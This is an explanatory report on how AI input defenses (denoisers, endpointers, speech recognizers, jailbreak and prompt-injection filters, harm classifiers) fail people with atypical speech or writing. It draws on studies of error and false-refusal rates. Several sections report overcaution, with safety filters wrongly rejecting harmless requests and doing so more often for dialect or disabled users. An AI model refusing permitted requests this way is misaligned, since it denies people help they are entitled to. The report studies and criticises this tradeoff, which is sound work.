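# Input Defenses and Their Costs for People with Atypical Speech or Writing

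## What do input defenses do to speech and writing?

An input defense is any step that checks, cleans or rewrites what a user says or types before an AI system acts on it. Companies use these defenses in chatbots, voice assistants and telephone agents to keep out background noise, fraud, requests for dangerous help, and text written to trick the model. Most rely on assumptions about ordinary speech or writing that regularly don't fit people who have dysarthria (slurred, weak or irregular speech caused by a disorder of the nerves or muscles used in speaking), a stutter, a strong accent or dyslexia, or who use a nonstandard dialect. Researchers know a good deal about how well speech recognition works for these groups and how harmful-text classifiers treat dialect. They know much less about how input defenses handle dyslexic spelling or how security defenses affect disabled speakers.

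### A spoken request

When a customer phones her bank and speaks to an automated agent, the first program to process the audio is often a denoiser, which tries to remove everything but speech. Some denoisers also try to remove every voice except the caller's, because the agent might otherwise mistake words from a television or another person in the room for hers. *The Voice on the Line* (2026) describes such a filter. Recordings in which only another person was talking set off the agent's speech detector 5.09 times a minute without the filter and 0.13 times with it. But with the filter, the detector missed 5.2% of the speech of a caller who was alone on the line, mostly in the first seconds. With a different filter, VoxLock, it missed 2.6%.

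The speech detector decides, for each short frame of audio, whether someone is speaking. The system uses its output for endpointing, which means deciding that the speaker has finished so that the system can stop listening and answer. Endpointing guards against delay and stray noise more than against attackers. *Window Size Matters* (2026), a benchmark of speech detectors, points out that a detector that misses speech cuts words. A detector that mistakes noise for speech can end a turn too early or too late.

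The simplest endpointing rule ends a speaker's turn after a set length of silence. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, describes this rule as the default for spoken conversations. The default length is 500 milliseconds, according to OpenAI's technical reference. With a shorter setting, the company warns, the model "may jump in on short pauses from the user". OpenAI also offers a mode in which a classifier estimates from the caller's words whether she has finished. That mode waits at most two, four or eight seconds, depending on how eager the developer sets the agent to be.

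Earlier voice systems transcribed the audio and gave the text to a language model, while many newer ones feed the audio to the model directly, which avoids losing information in transcription. *Scalable Context Orchestration for Serving LLMs Over Voice* (2026) describes both designs. OpenAI's voice models are of the newer kind. A developer can still ask for a transcript, but a separate program produces it, and OpenAI advises treating it as guidance about what the caller said. If a safety check uses that transcript, a transcription error can trigger it even when the main model has processed the audio correctly.

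A bank also has reason to examine the audio because a fraudster can clone a customer's voice with speech software and ask for the same transfer. A fake-voice detector labels the recording as human or computer-generated. If it labels the customer's voice as human, the system forwards her words as text, or as audio with a transcript, and can apply the same checks as it does to a typed request.

### A typed request

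Another user types into a chatbot, "How do I kill the mold in my bathroom?" Before the main model sees the question, the system may check it for attack text, such as a jailbreak, which gets a model to ignore its safety rules, or a prompt injection, which smuggles in instructions that the model follows as if they came from its operator. For example, *SAFESHIELD* (2026), a safety framework for small language models, lets requests that match a list of known harmless patterns straight through. It rejects any other request that matches a rule for known harmful forms or that a detector called Llama Prompt Guard 2 flags as an attack. Rejected requests get no further processing.

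A perplexity filter rejects text to which a language model assigns too low a probability. It targets the near-gibberish strings that an automated search can produce and that make a model comply with a forbidden question when added to it. A paraphrasing defense counters the same attack by having one model reword the request before the main model receives it. Rewording tends to break the attack string, which depends on its exact characters, but an honest question should in principle keep its meaning.

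A harm classifier labels text as harmful or harmless based on what the user wants. Developers call it a guard model when it protects a chatbot. It is meant to prevent serious help with serious crimes. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, which is mainly about weapons of mass destruction, reports that the company's first such classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. The main model receives the question about mold only after all these checks, and it can also refuse.

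Few systems run all of these steps. The large laboratories combine several, as *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) notes, because no single safeguard is reliable enough alone.

### Rates and thresholds

Most detectors give each input a score and flag the input when its score passes a threshold. For example, a detector might score 100 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests from 0 to 1. With the threshold at 0.5, it flags 90 of the harmful requests and 50 of the harmless ones. Its true positive rate, the share of harmful inputs it flags, is 90%, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless inputs it flags, is 5%. With the threshold at 0.9, it might flag 60 harmful and 10 harmless requests, for rates of 60% and 1%. Raising the threshold therefore means wrongly rejecting fewer users but missing more attacks.

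Because most real requests are harmless, even a small false positive rate can cause many wrongful rejections. If 100 of every 100,000 requests are attacks, the detector with a threshold of 0.5 stops 90 attacks and rejects 4,995 harmless requests, about 55 for each attack stopped.

Real detectors show the same tradeoff. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, the manual for part of a toolkit for guarding chatbots, reports that one check catches 31.19% of jailbreaks at its default threshold, with a false positive rate of 7.44%. Other design choices matter as much as the threshold. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) used a language model to judge whether a text hides an attack, and tested four wordings of the judge's instructions. Depending on the wording, the judge caught between 11% of attacks (false positive rate 1.4%) and 93% (false positive rate 18.9%).

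That 18.9% is an average. The same judge wrongly flagged 40.6% of one collection of harmless requests and 91.1% of a set of harmless emails. A detector's false positive rate therefore depends on the harmless text it is tested on, and it can be quite different for somebody else's text.

Errors also add up when a request must pass several checks. If five checks each wrongly stop 1% of a person's requests, and their errors are independent, together they stop about 5%. If each stops 5%, together they stop about 23%. In practice the errors are not independent, since every later check receives the same garbled transcript.

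Speech recognition is measured by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words in a transcript divided by the number of words in the reference transcript, a record of what the person said. If someone says "set a timer for five minutes" and the system returns "set timer for for nine minutes", one word is missing, one is added and one is wrong, so the rate is three out of six, or 50%. The measure counts all three errors equally, although only "nine" would set the timer wrong.

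### How a defense fails a harmless user

The most obvious failure is rejection. Anthropic runs automated checks on every request to its Claude Fable models, and its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains what happens when a request is flagged. Often a less capable model answers and the user sees a notice. Some requests get no answer. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses until she edits the message or picks another model. These outcomes are annoying, but she at least knows that something happened.

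A defense can also change a request's meaning before letting it through. A denoiser may remove a faint consonant, or a recognizer may turn a broken word into other words. Rewording can also change the meaning. In African American English (AAE), a rule-governed dialect, "he be working" means that he works regularly, so a model that rewrites it as "he is working" changes the claim. The user may never see the altered version, and some users could not check it if they did. *Toward Fairness in AI for People with Disabilities* (Guo, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a profoundly deaf person who has to trust automatic captions.

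In other cases the system puts the work back on the person, who must repeat, rephrase or give up. Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, surveyed 61 people in the United States who stutter. Of the 59 who answered questions about what kept them from using voice assistants more, 36 named being cut off before they had finished, and 22 said they often or always revise what they say because of recognition errors. One participant described a vicious circle in which fear of being cut off led to rushing, which made the stutter worse. Thirteen participants said speaking took too much physical effort, so repeating themselves is harder for them than for most users.

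Speakers also adapt to the machine. *Unheard in the Digital Age* (Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić, 2026) reviews research in which they slow down, avoid certain words or change their rhythm, and some stop using the machine. These losses are easy to miss because a company's logs contain the reworded request that worked but nothing from the person who stopped trying.

### Why rare input looks suspect

A developer without a full list of attacks can try to catch unusual ones by modeling ordinary input and flagging whatever differs greatly from it. But input can be unusual for many reasons. Guo and colleagues discuss this method as outlier detection, which systems typically use for punitive purposes such as catching fraud. Some websites, for instance, use the time a person takes on a task as a sign of whether they are a human or a bot. Someone who reads slowly because of dyslexia, or who operates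 a computer through a single switch, will also have unusual times. Guo and colleagues present most of their points as hypotheses for others to test.

The same thing happens even when developers aren't thinking about attackers. According to Lea and colleagues, developers tune endpointers mostly on people who do not stutter, and for the fastest possible reply. The resulting rule about silence suits fluent speakers.

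More varied training data would help but would not be enough. Trewin (2018) argues in *AI Fairness for People with Disabilities* that some people will always be outliers, however representative the data, and that systems need ways to recognize and handle them.

A low average refusal rate can hide a much higher rate for a small group. In one month of traffic, Anthropic's newer classifiers refused 0.05% of harmless queries. If a group sent 1% of those queries, its refusal rate could have been as high as 5%, a hundred times the average, but only if all the refused harmless queries came from that group.

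Some false alarms have causes other than rarity. One of NVIDIA's two perplexity checks flags text that is long and *predictable*, as many hand-written jailbreaks are. The other flags improbable text at the start or end of a request. NVIDIA warns that both will produce significantly more false positives on anything other than English prose, including computer code. Harm classifiers may have learned to associate the words of a dialect with abuse.

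### The people concerned

**Dysarthria** results from nervous system damage that weakens or disorganizes the movements of the lips, tongue, jaw and vocal cords. *Voice‐Assisted Technology as a Potential Tool for Addressing Speech and Voice Concerns* describes how the voice tends to become quiet, breathy and imprecise in Parkinson's disease, and how many patients feel that they are shouting when they speak at normal volume. A man with Parkinson's might ask his phone to call his daughter in what feels to him like a loud voice, but speak too quietly to trigger the speech detector.

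There is no firm count of people with dysarthria. More than 8.5 million people had Parkinson's in 2019, and *Catering to patients with Parkinson's disease* estimates that 40% to 70% of people with the disease have a motor speech disorder, the category that includes dysarthria. That is roughly 3.4 to 6 million people. Cleveland Clinic, a US hospital group, gives a higher share, 70% to 100%. Stroke adds many more people. *Stroke-associated dysarthria* cites British figures of about half of patients in the acute phase and 27% in the following six months.

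**Stuttering** interrupts speech with repetitions ("p-p-pop"), drawn-out sounds, and blocks, in which the speaker knows the word but briefly cannot say it. If a person says "What is", blocks for a second, and then says "the weather", an assistant with a 500-millisecond silence limit tries to answer "What is". More than 3 million Americans stutter, about 1%, according to *Quick Statistics About Voice, Speech, Language* from NIDCD, the US institute for research on communication disorders. Worldwide, more than 70 million people stutter, according to the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA, 2024).

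The other three groups are harder to count, partly because their boundaries are less clear. An **accent** is strong only in relation to the speech that a system learned from. A Spanish speaker whose "ship" sounds like "sheep" may be fluent and still get the wrong transcript. **Dyslexic spelling** might turn a question into "whot is the wether tomoro", which most readers understand at once. Guo and colleagues cite some evidence that spelling correctors and query rewriters handle such spelling badly. Estimates of how many people have dyslexia depend on where researchers draw the line on reading tests. A **nonstandard dialect** has its own consistent grammar, as in the "he be working" of AAE. Most studies compare AAE with Standard American English (SAE). The US Census Bureau's American Community Survey asks about languages other than English spoken at home, but not about dialects of English.

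A stutter changes the timing of speech, an accent changes its sounds, and dysarthria can change timing, sounds and loudness. All three mostly disappear when the person types. Dyslexic spelling changes letters but not grammar, and it disappears when the person speaks. Dialect affects grammar and vocabulary, so it reaches the text checks whether the person types or is accurately transcribed. An endpointer that waits longer may help a person who blocks but not a fluent speaker with an accent, and a perplexity filter that accepts AAE may still reject "tomoro". Results may not generalize even within one group. Some of the people Lea and colleagues recorded blocked often and rarely repeated a sound, while others did the reverse.

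Some people belong to more than one group. Amaechi-Okorie and Radeljić give the example of a person who stutters and speaks a regional dialect, for whom a speech recognizer's errors can compound. A study that recruits one group at a time will not measure this effect.

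## How unequal is speech recognition to begin with?

Any defense that handles speech adds errors to those the recognizer already makes, and the recognizer's error rate depends heavily on the speaker. In tests from September 2025, the leading commercial recognizers had word error rates of 1% to 2% for people with mild dysarthria, about as low as for anyone. For people with severe dysarthria, every recognizer in the same tests had a word error rate above 50%. The gaps for dialects and accents are smaller, but newer systems have not reliably closed them.

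### African American English

The best-known measurement, *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020), is now mostly of historical interest because the systems it tested date from 2020 or earlier. The researchers ran recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans through recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft. They used 2,141 clips per group, averaging 17 seconds and matched by length and by the speaker's age and gender. The mean word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's system was the most accurate, at 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, at 45% and 23%. The difference in practice was larger than these averages suggest. If a transcript with an error rate above 50% is unusable, 23% of the Black speakers' clips failed, compared with 1.6% of the white speakers' clips.

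Dialect seems to explain much of this. A linguist counted the features of AAE per word in 150 of the clips. Speakers from Rochester, New York, used the fewest (0.047 per word) and had a median error rate of 20%, close to that of the white speakers. Speakers from Princeville, North Carolina, used the most (0.19 per word) and had a median error rate of 38%.

Speech recognizers of that period combined an acoustic model, which links sounds to words, with a language model, which estimates which words are likely to follow one another. Koenecke and colleagues tried to find out which of the two caused the gap. They could not inspect the commercial language models, so they used public ones such as GPT-2 and measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of reasonable ways to continue a phrase. The Black speakers' words were slightly easier to predict than the white speakers', with a lower perplexity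 (45 against 55), probably in part because the Black speakers used fewer different words. The researchers then took 206 phrases of five to eight words that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, word for word. Apple's error rate on these was 28% for Black speakers and 12% for white speakers, and Microsoft's was 13% and 7%. Since the words were identical, the likely cause is pronunciation and rhythm.

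However, an average can hide problems with particular sentences. GPT-2 assigned a perplexity of 305 to "he a pastor", which is grammatical in African American English, and 67 to "he's a pastor". This difference matters little for the 2020 error rates, but it matters for any defense that rejects improbable text.

The study's Black speakers lived in the eastern United States and its white speakers in California, so region could account for some of the gap. *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (Scott, Liang and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by using only speakers from Washington State. All of them said listed words in the same short frame ("write ... today"), so grammar and vocabulary could not differ. Across four commercial systems as of 2022, the mean error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 15% for white speakers, 23% for ChicanX speakers (Americans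 of Mexican descent) and 21% for members of the Yakama, a Native American people. A gap remains within one region, but the evidence is thin because each group had only four speakers and IBM's system had the same error rate, 21%, for African American and white speakers.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) examines how two features of the dialect affect five recognizers: the shortening of final consonant clusters, as in "tes'" for "test", and the null copula, the omission of "is" or "are", as in "she happy". The study used 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers from the same collection of interviews that supplied Koenecke's Black speakers. Shortened clusters mainly caused errors in the word they occurred in, while the null copula had a larger effect on the error rate of the whole utterance. When both occurred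 together, their effects added up without compounding, although a moderate interaction remains possible. Larger models made fewer errors overall but did not consistently reduce the effect of either feature.

This seems to conflict with the 2020 finding that grammar was not the cause. Both results can be true, because one is an average over all clips and the other covers only sentences with a particular construction. Word error rate also exaggerates some of these errors. If a recognizer writes "she is happy" for "she happy", it has added one word to a two-word sentence, which is a 50% error rate, but the meaning is the same. Other errors change the meaning. Mojarad and Tang cite an earlier example in which a recognizer may turn "be comin'", meaning "regularly comes", into "became".

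Current open models make far fewer errors, but some have larger relative gaps. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) reports error rates by race for several of them:

| Recognizer | White speakers | Black speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 9.4% | 10.2% |
| Granite Speech 8B (IBM) | 7.6% | 12.1% |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B (NVIDIA) | 4.9% | 11.7% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B (Alibaba) | 2.8% | 8.5% |

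Whisper has the smallest relative gap between Black and white speakers and Qwen3-ASR the largest, at threefold, but Qwen3-ASR transcribes both groups more accurately. Choosing a system by the ratio alone would therefore favor the one that serves both groups worse. The figures need some care, since Whisper's error rate for Asian speakers was 3.3%, far lower than for white speakers. Speech from different groups in such a collection probably differs in more than accent or dialect.

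### Accents

A larger model can be worse for some accents. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* compares two sizes of Whisper on Common Voice, a public collection of mostly read sentences. The larger model made fewer errors for speakers from Australia, Canada, England and the United States, with an error rate of 3.6% for Canadians. Its error rate was higher than the smaller model's for Indian accents (19.0% against 13.2%) and African accents (13.0% against 11.5%).

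In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) asked whether such gaps shrink over time. They ran 16 recognizers released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of recordings, seven with second-language speakers of English and one with accents from the British Isles. For each set, they measured the gap in error rate between a standard accent, either mainstream American or southern British, and the accent with the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points (Irish English) to 26 (Vietnamese-accented readings from *The Little Prince*).

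The gap shrank significantly with release date in only two of the eight sets. In one of them, the system that did best on Vietnamese-accented English still had a gap of 10 points. In the British Isles set, the gap grew again with the latest releases and returned to its four-year average.

Progress for minority accents was also more erratic. On one list of short sentences, Meta's MMS, a 2023 system meant to cover many languages, had an error rate 65 points higher for native speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, than the system before it, a version of Whisper. The setbacks for American English were much smaller. Developers may not have noticed, since only 12 of the 61 evaluations they had reported for these systems considered accents at all.

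Metzger and colleagues picked the worst accent in each set, so their results look somewhat worse than the typical speaker's experience. The 16 systems come from different organizations with different aims, so a decline from one to another does not mean that any single product got worse. But it does mean that a company that replaces its recognizer cannot assume that its users with accents will benefit. A test of a defense's effect also has to keep the recognizer fixed, because changing the recognizer could have a much larger effect than the defense.

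### Dysarthria

Alsayegh and Masood (2026), in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models on Dysarthric Speech*, tested eight commercial services in September 2025. Four were conventional recognizers: AssemblyAI, Whisper and two versions of Deepgram's Nova-3. The other four, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, were multimodal language models, which accept audio and can follow written instructions about it. The hope is that these models can use context to work out a slurred word.

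The recordings come from TORGO, a public collection of speech by people with cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. The researchers used 732 utterances of at least three words from eight speakers wearing head-mounted microphones. They capped each utterance's error rate at 100%, because the rate can exceed that when a recognizer adds many words.

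| Severity | Speakers | Best service | Worst service | Transcripts with no errors | Transcripts at the 100% cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 2 | 0.9% (GPT-4o) | 7.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 87.2% | 0.6% |
| Moderate | 2 | 17.7% (Whisper) | 31.6% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 42.7% | 5.4% |
| Severe | 4 | 51.8% (AssemblyAI) | 68.8% (Gemini 2.5 Flash) | 9.9% | 27.8% |

The last two columns pool all eight services. For severe dysarthria, the average hides wide variation between requests. About one in ten came through perfectly and more than one in four failed completely, so a user could hardly predict the result. Average error rates across the services also differed between speakers in the severe group, at 49.3% for one person and 77.5% for another.

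The multimodal models did no better than conventional recognizers on severe dysarthria, and some of their errors were harder to notice. GPT-4o turned "The misguided souls have lost their way" into "The soldiers have lost." A system that receives obvious nonsense can ask the caller to repeat herself, but it has no reason to do so when the wrong sentence is fluent. Other errors were easier to spot. In 38 of 284 severe utterances, GPT-4o wrote text in another language, and "Usually minus several buttons" came out as something resembling Welsh. Gemini 2.5 Flash once produced about 4,019 words for an eight-word sentence.

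Prompts reduced errors for some models. The researchers compared no prompt with three prompts that asked for a word-for-word English transcript. One described dysarthric speech and told the model not to guess at unclear words, another left out the part about guessing, and the third was two short sentences. For severe dysarthria, GPT-4o's error rate fell from 60.1% to between 52.9% and 54.5%, and GPT-4o Mini's fell from 66.0% to about 55%. The three prompts helped these models about equally, apparently because each stopped most of the drift into other languages. The Gemini models, which rarely drifted, did not improve for severe dysarthria. For moderate dysarthria, Gemini 2.5 Pro's error rate rose from 22.5% to 27.1% with the longest prompt. A developer therefore has to test a prompt on each model and severity level before relying on it.

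Transcripts with high word error rates mostly lost the speaker's meaning too. Of 1,857 transcripts with a word error rate of at least 50%, only 23 scored high on an automatic measure of similarity in meaning.

The main weakness is the small number of speakers, since four people cannot represent everyone with severe dysarthria. The study also excluded one- and two-word utterances, which leaves out many smart-home commands, such as "lights off". Alsayegh and Masood did not score TORGO's seven speakers without dysarthria, but the very low error rates for the mild group suggest that the recordings were not the problem. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

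These baselines also make it harder to measure the burden a defense adds. If a transcript is already completely wrong, a denoiser cannot raise its capped error rate. A defense may therefore appear to do little harm to people with severe dysarthria only because the recognizer was already failing them. The damage may be clearer in the moderate group, whose transcripts can still get much worse.

### Stuttered speech

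Besides their survey, Lea and colleagues at Apple collected recordings from 91 people who stutter and ran them through Apple's recognizer. Participants phrased 121 voice assistant commands in their own words, from prompts such as "Find the lyrics to a song that you like", and most also dictated ten text messages. A speech-language pathologist had rated each person's stutter as mild if it affected up to 5% of words, moderate if it affected 6% to 20%, and severe if it affected more.

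The average word error rate was 4.8% for people with a mild stutter, 13.6% for moderate and 49.2% for severe. The rate for mild stutters is in line with what developers report for the general public. Results varied widely within the severe group, where 27% of people had error rates under 10%. Error rates rose strongly with repetitions of part of a word ("be-be-become") or a whole word, but not significantly with blocks or drawn-out sounds. Four in five errors were added words, often because the recognizer transcribed a repeated syllable as a separate word.

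Errors in the transcript did not always lead to a wrong response. The assistant then had to identify the intended command, and it chose wrongly for 18.4% of the severe group's requests, far lower than the word error rate would suggest. This step doesn't help people dictating messages, who need the transcript itself to be accurate.

Two simple changes reduced errors for the 41 people in the second round of recording, all of whom had moderate or severe stutters. Adjusting the recognizer to favor likely word sequences and penalize added words cut their average error rate from 25.4% to 12.4%. Deleting improbable repetitions and stray uses of "oh" from the transcript then lowered it to 9.9%. The share of misunderstood commands fell from 10.4% to 5.4%. However, a recognizer that relies more on likely phrases may do worse on rare words, and deletion can remove a repetition the speaker intended,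 as in "I am so so happy".

General progress helped too. On the same recordings, Apple's 2017 recognizer had an error rate of 29.5% and its 2022 recognizer 19.9%. But *On the Difficulty of Token-Level Modeling of Dysfluency and Fluency Shaping Artifacts* (2025) reports that stuttered speech remains hard for large recognizers, and that the techniques many people learn in speech therapy to suppress a stutter also make recognition harder, because they change the sound and rhythm of speech. A speaker can therefore get a poor transcript even when she does not audibly stutter.

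### Why devices stop listening too soon

Being cut off is a separate failure from being misheard. The endpointer that Lea and colleagues tested estimates, for each short stretch of audio, the probability that the person has finished speaking, using cues such as the length of the silence and the chance that the latest word is the last one. When the estimate passes a threshold, the device stops listening.

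Suppose someone who stutters says "set an alarm for seven", blocks, and then says "thirty". During the block there is little or no sound, and the words so far already make a complete command, so the device may stop listening and set the alarm for seven. Even a recognizer that transcribed every word correctly could not prevent this, because it would never receive "thirty".

In the survey, 25 of the 61 participants said that voice assistants always or often cut them off, and another 31 said that it happened sometimes or rarely. Of the 57 people who had at least some experience of being cut off, 44 blamed a pause or block. Wake words such as "Hey Siri" worked only sometimes, rarely or never for 25 people. About a third of those familiar with assistants used one daily, compared with an outside estimate of 57% for the US public. Of the 61 participants, 53 were at least somewhat interested in an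 assistant that understood them accurately, so lack of interest does not explain the lower use.

The recordings confirmed the complaint. With a threshold set to cut off 3% of utterances from the general population, Apple's endpointer cut off 23.8% of those from the 41 people in the second round, and more than half for seven of them. Cut-offs rose most strongly with the rate of blocks (a correlation of 0.64), and also with part-word repetitions and fillers such as "um". The 3% target was set on other recordings, so the two figures do not compare fluent and stuttering people on the same task, but the task alone is unlikely to explain a difference of that size.

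Lea and colleagues then raised the threshold. They used the first 50 participants to find three new settings, each chosen so that 3% of utterances at one level of severity would be cut off, and tested them on the other 41. Delay here means the time between the end of speech and when the system stops listening.

| Threshold tuned on | Utterances cut off | Median delay | 95th-percentile delay |
|---|---|---|---|
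| General population | 23.8% | 0.45 s | 1.27 s |
| People with a mild stutter | 4.9% | 1.67 s | 2.75 s |
| People with a moderate stutter | 2.5% | 2.19 s | 3.17 s |
| People with a severe stutter | 0.8% | 3.10 s | 3.84 s |

The first step, an extra 1.2 seconds of waiting, removed about four-fifths of the cut-offs. Each later step added another half second or more for a gain of about two percentage points. The extra 1.2 seconds is probably worthwhile for someone who blocks often and irritating for someone who never does, so the researchers suggest letting people choose.

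Another solution is a button that the user holds down while speaking, which removes the need for an endpointer. All 27 survey participants whose device had one called it useful, and some said they felt less rushed. The button does not help with a smart speaker across the room or an automated agent on the telephone.

These were offline tests on recordings that people made alone in quiet places. Nobody used the improved system in a live exchange, where the fear of interruption may make a stutter worse. The endpointer is also several years old, and its results do not transfer directly to current voice agents, but the tradeoff between responding quickly and cutting speakers off remains. OpenAI's default silence limit of 500 milliseconds is close to the median delay of the endpointer that cut off nearly a quarter of the utterances, though a fixed silence limit may cut off more or fewer utterances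 than that model at the same delay.

### Should a repeated syllable count as an error?

All these error rates depend on the reference transcript, and stuttered speech has two reasonable ones. An intended transcript contains what the person meant to say, such as "I want to go", which is what someone dictating an email wants. A verbatim transcript also contains the repetitions and fillers, such as "I I want to uhmm go", which a speech therapist needs when assessing a stutter.

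Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026), in *What Counts as an Error?*, scored 11 recognizers against both, using 3,430 segments of interviews with people who stutter. The choice changed which system looked best:

| Recognizer | Error rate, intended | Rank | Error rate, verbatim | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Canary-1B-v2 | 13.9% | 1 | 22.0% | 2 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 16.1% | 2 | 25.0% | 3 |
| NVIDIA Transducer | 23.8% | 3 | 28.3% | 6 |
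| NVIDIA CTC | 27.4% | 5 | 17.2% | 1 |

This happens because the systems produce text differently. Canary and Whisper choose each word based partly on the words they have already written, so they tend to smooth a broken phrase into a likely one. The CTC model (connectionist temporal classification, a training method) relies mainly on the sound at each moment and tends to write down the fragments. NVIDIA trained several of its models on largely the same data, which suggests that the method itself makes a difference. The pattern has exceptions, however. One weak system of the first type, from the SpeechBrain toolkit, did better on the verbatim reference, and two CTC models scored almost the same on both references.

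Even the best system for transcribing intended speech often failed to recover what the speaker meant to say. When one speaker said "I had therapy" with several repetitions, Canary returned "I had the tape, the tape, the repeat." Whisper turned a stuttered "you're a bully" into "your your bullet". A harm classifier would then receive a word associated with weapons that the speaker never said. Scoring rules can also count correct transcripts as errors, as when Whisper was marked down for writing "20 percent" where the reference had "twenty percent".

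In the Apple study, Lea and colleagues scored transcripts against the words annotators judged the speaker to have intended, so a recognizer that accurately transcribed a repeated word was marked wrong. Deleting repetitions and "oh" from the transcripts, with no other change, lowered the average error rate from 25.4% to 18.1%. Roughly seven points of the original error rate therefore came from these extra words, and the rest came mostly from misrecognized speech.

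The choice of reference transcript also affects any test of a defense. If a denoiser removed some of a speaker's repeated syllables along with the background noise, recognition accuracy would probably improve when measured against the intended transcript and worsen when measured against the verbatim one. A researcher who reported only one of these scores could make the same denoiser look helpful or harmful.

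## Do denoisers remove atypical speech?

Denoisers trained on typical voices can damage atypical speech. In the clearest test, on sentences spoken by people with dysarthria, they raised a speech recognizer's errors by at least two-thirds, while barely changing its errors on typical speakers. There is less direct evidence that denoisers delete unusual sounds. Much of the harm affects all speakers, because recent recognizers transcribe noisy recordings better than denoised ones. Some researchers also use denoising to block attacks, but the effect of this on people with atypical speech is largely unknown.

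### How a denoiser picks out speech

A common type of denoiser estimates how much of the sound is speech at each moment and frequency. *When De-noising Hurts* (Chondhekar, Murukuri and colleagues, 2025) describes how one of these, MetricGAN+, works. The program cuts the recording into short windows and measures how strong each frequency is in each window, which gives a grid of numbers. A neural network then assigns each cell a value between 0 and 1, and these values form a mask. The program multiplies each cell by its mask value and turns the grid back into sound.

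Developers train such a network on clean recordings with added noise, so they know what the output should be. *Generalizability of Predictive and Generative Speech Enhancement Models to Pathological Speakers* (Hou, Jukić and Kodrasi, 2025) describes a standard target for the mask, the ratio of clean to noisy strength in each cell. If a cell has a strength of 4 in the noisy recording and 3 in the clean one, the mask value for that cell should be 0.75.

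In use, the network has no clean recording, so it relies on what speech usually looked like in training. A typical vowel shows up as strong, evenly spaced bands, unlike the hiss of a fan. The breathy voice common in Parkinson's disease contains a lot of turbulent air, which looks more like hiss. A slurred consonant may be too faint to stand out. If the network gives a weak "t" a value of 0.1, the "t" is practically gone. This is a plausible explanation of the damage, but most studies measure only the result.

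Generative denoisers instead learn what clean speech sounds like and build a new recording that resembles it, using the noisy one as a guide. Diffusion models, the best-known kind, start from a very noisy signal and remove the noise in many small steps. Building a new recording makes "repair" possible, but it also allows a different kind of error. According to *ArtiFree* (2025), ordinary denoisers mostly distort or suppress existing speech, while diffusion models can also insert or swap speech sounds and add breathing that was never there. An unclear "sip" might come out as a crisp "ship", with no sign of the error in the audio. *Reducing Linguistic Hallucination in LM-Based Speech Enhancement via Noise-Invariant Acoustic-Semantic Distillation* (2026) compared a range of generative systems. Only two, including the paper's own, produced fewer word errors than the untouched noisy audio on both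 sets of recordings in its main comparison.

Hou, Jukić and Kodrasi found that two denoisers helped people with Parkinson's less than typical speakers. They trained an ordinary model and a generative one on 23 hours of Spanish from healthy speakers, then tested both on recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's and 50 without, mixed with bus, cafe and street noise. The ordinary model raised PESQ, an automatic estimate of speech quality on a scale of roughly 1 to 4.5, by 0.89 for typical speakers and 0.63 for those with Parkinson's. The generative model raised it by 0.52 for typical speakers and 0.31 for those with Parkinson's. On an automatic measure of intelligibility that runs from 0 to 1, the generative model's gains were 0.06 for typical speakers and 0.01 for those with Parkinson's.

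Both models still helped people with Parkinson's on average, but less than they helped other speakers. Further training on recordings from both groups roughly doubled the ordinary model's gain for Parkinson's speakers, to 1.25, and narrowed the PESQ gap between the groups from 0.26 to 0.15. The generative model also improved considerably, but its gap stayed at about 0.2.

Collections of disordered speech are small, so Hou, Hermann and Kodrasi (2026), in *Data Augmentation for Pathological Speech Enhancement*, tested ways to get more training data from one. Mixing the same voices with more noise worked best. Adding cloned voices made both models worse once there were as many cloned as real recordings, probably because the cloning software had learned from typical speakers and its copies did not sound much like the originals. Even with the best method, a gap remained between typical and disordered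 speakers.

These scores describe the sound of a recording. A voice assistant needs the words, and there the picture is worse.

### Why recent recognizers do better without a denoiser

Chondhekar and colleagues at EkaCare, an Indian company that makes software for transcribing medical consultations, used 500 recordings of mock consultations, mostly in English, acted out by the company's employees. They added hospital background noise, short bursts such as beeps and slamming doors, or plain random noise, each at three levels. Four recognizers then transcribed every recording with and without MetricGAN+. They measured errors with a semantic word error rate, which treats "5mg" and "five milligrams" as the same.

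Denoising raised the error rate in all 40 combinations of recognizer and noise condition, by 1.1 to 46.6 percentage points. The table shows the error rates for background noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels, meaning the speech had ten times the power of the noise.

| Recognizer | Noisy audio | After denoising |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v3 (OpenAI) | 8.82% | 25.83% |
| Parakeet (NVIDIA) | 10.86% | 16.79% |
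| Gemini Flash 2.0 (Google) | 7.34% | 12.32% |
| Parrotlet-a (EkaCare) | 4.22% | 9.24% |

The denoiser raised error rates by 1.3 to 3.2 points even on the original recordings, with no added noise. The largest increase was 46.6 points, for Gemini on recordings with loud random noise.

The study tested only one denoiser, which its developers had optimized for how speech sounds to people. The noise was artificial and added after the speech was recorded, so the study could not capture how people raise their voices in a noisy ward. It was also not designed to compare groups of speakers.

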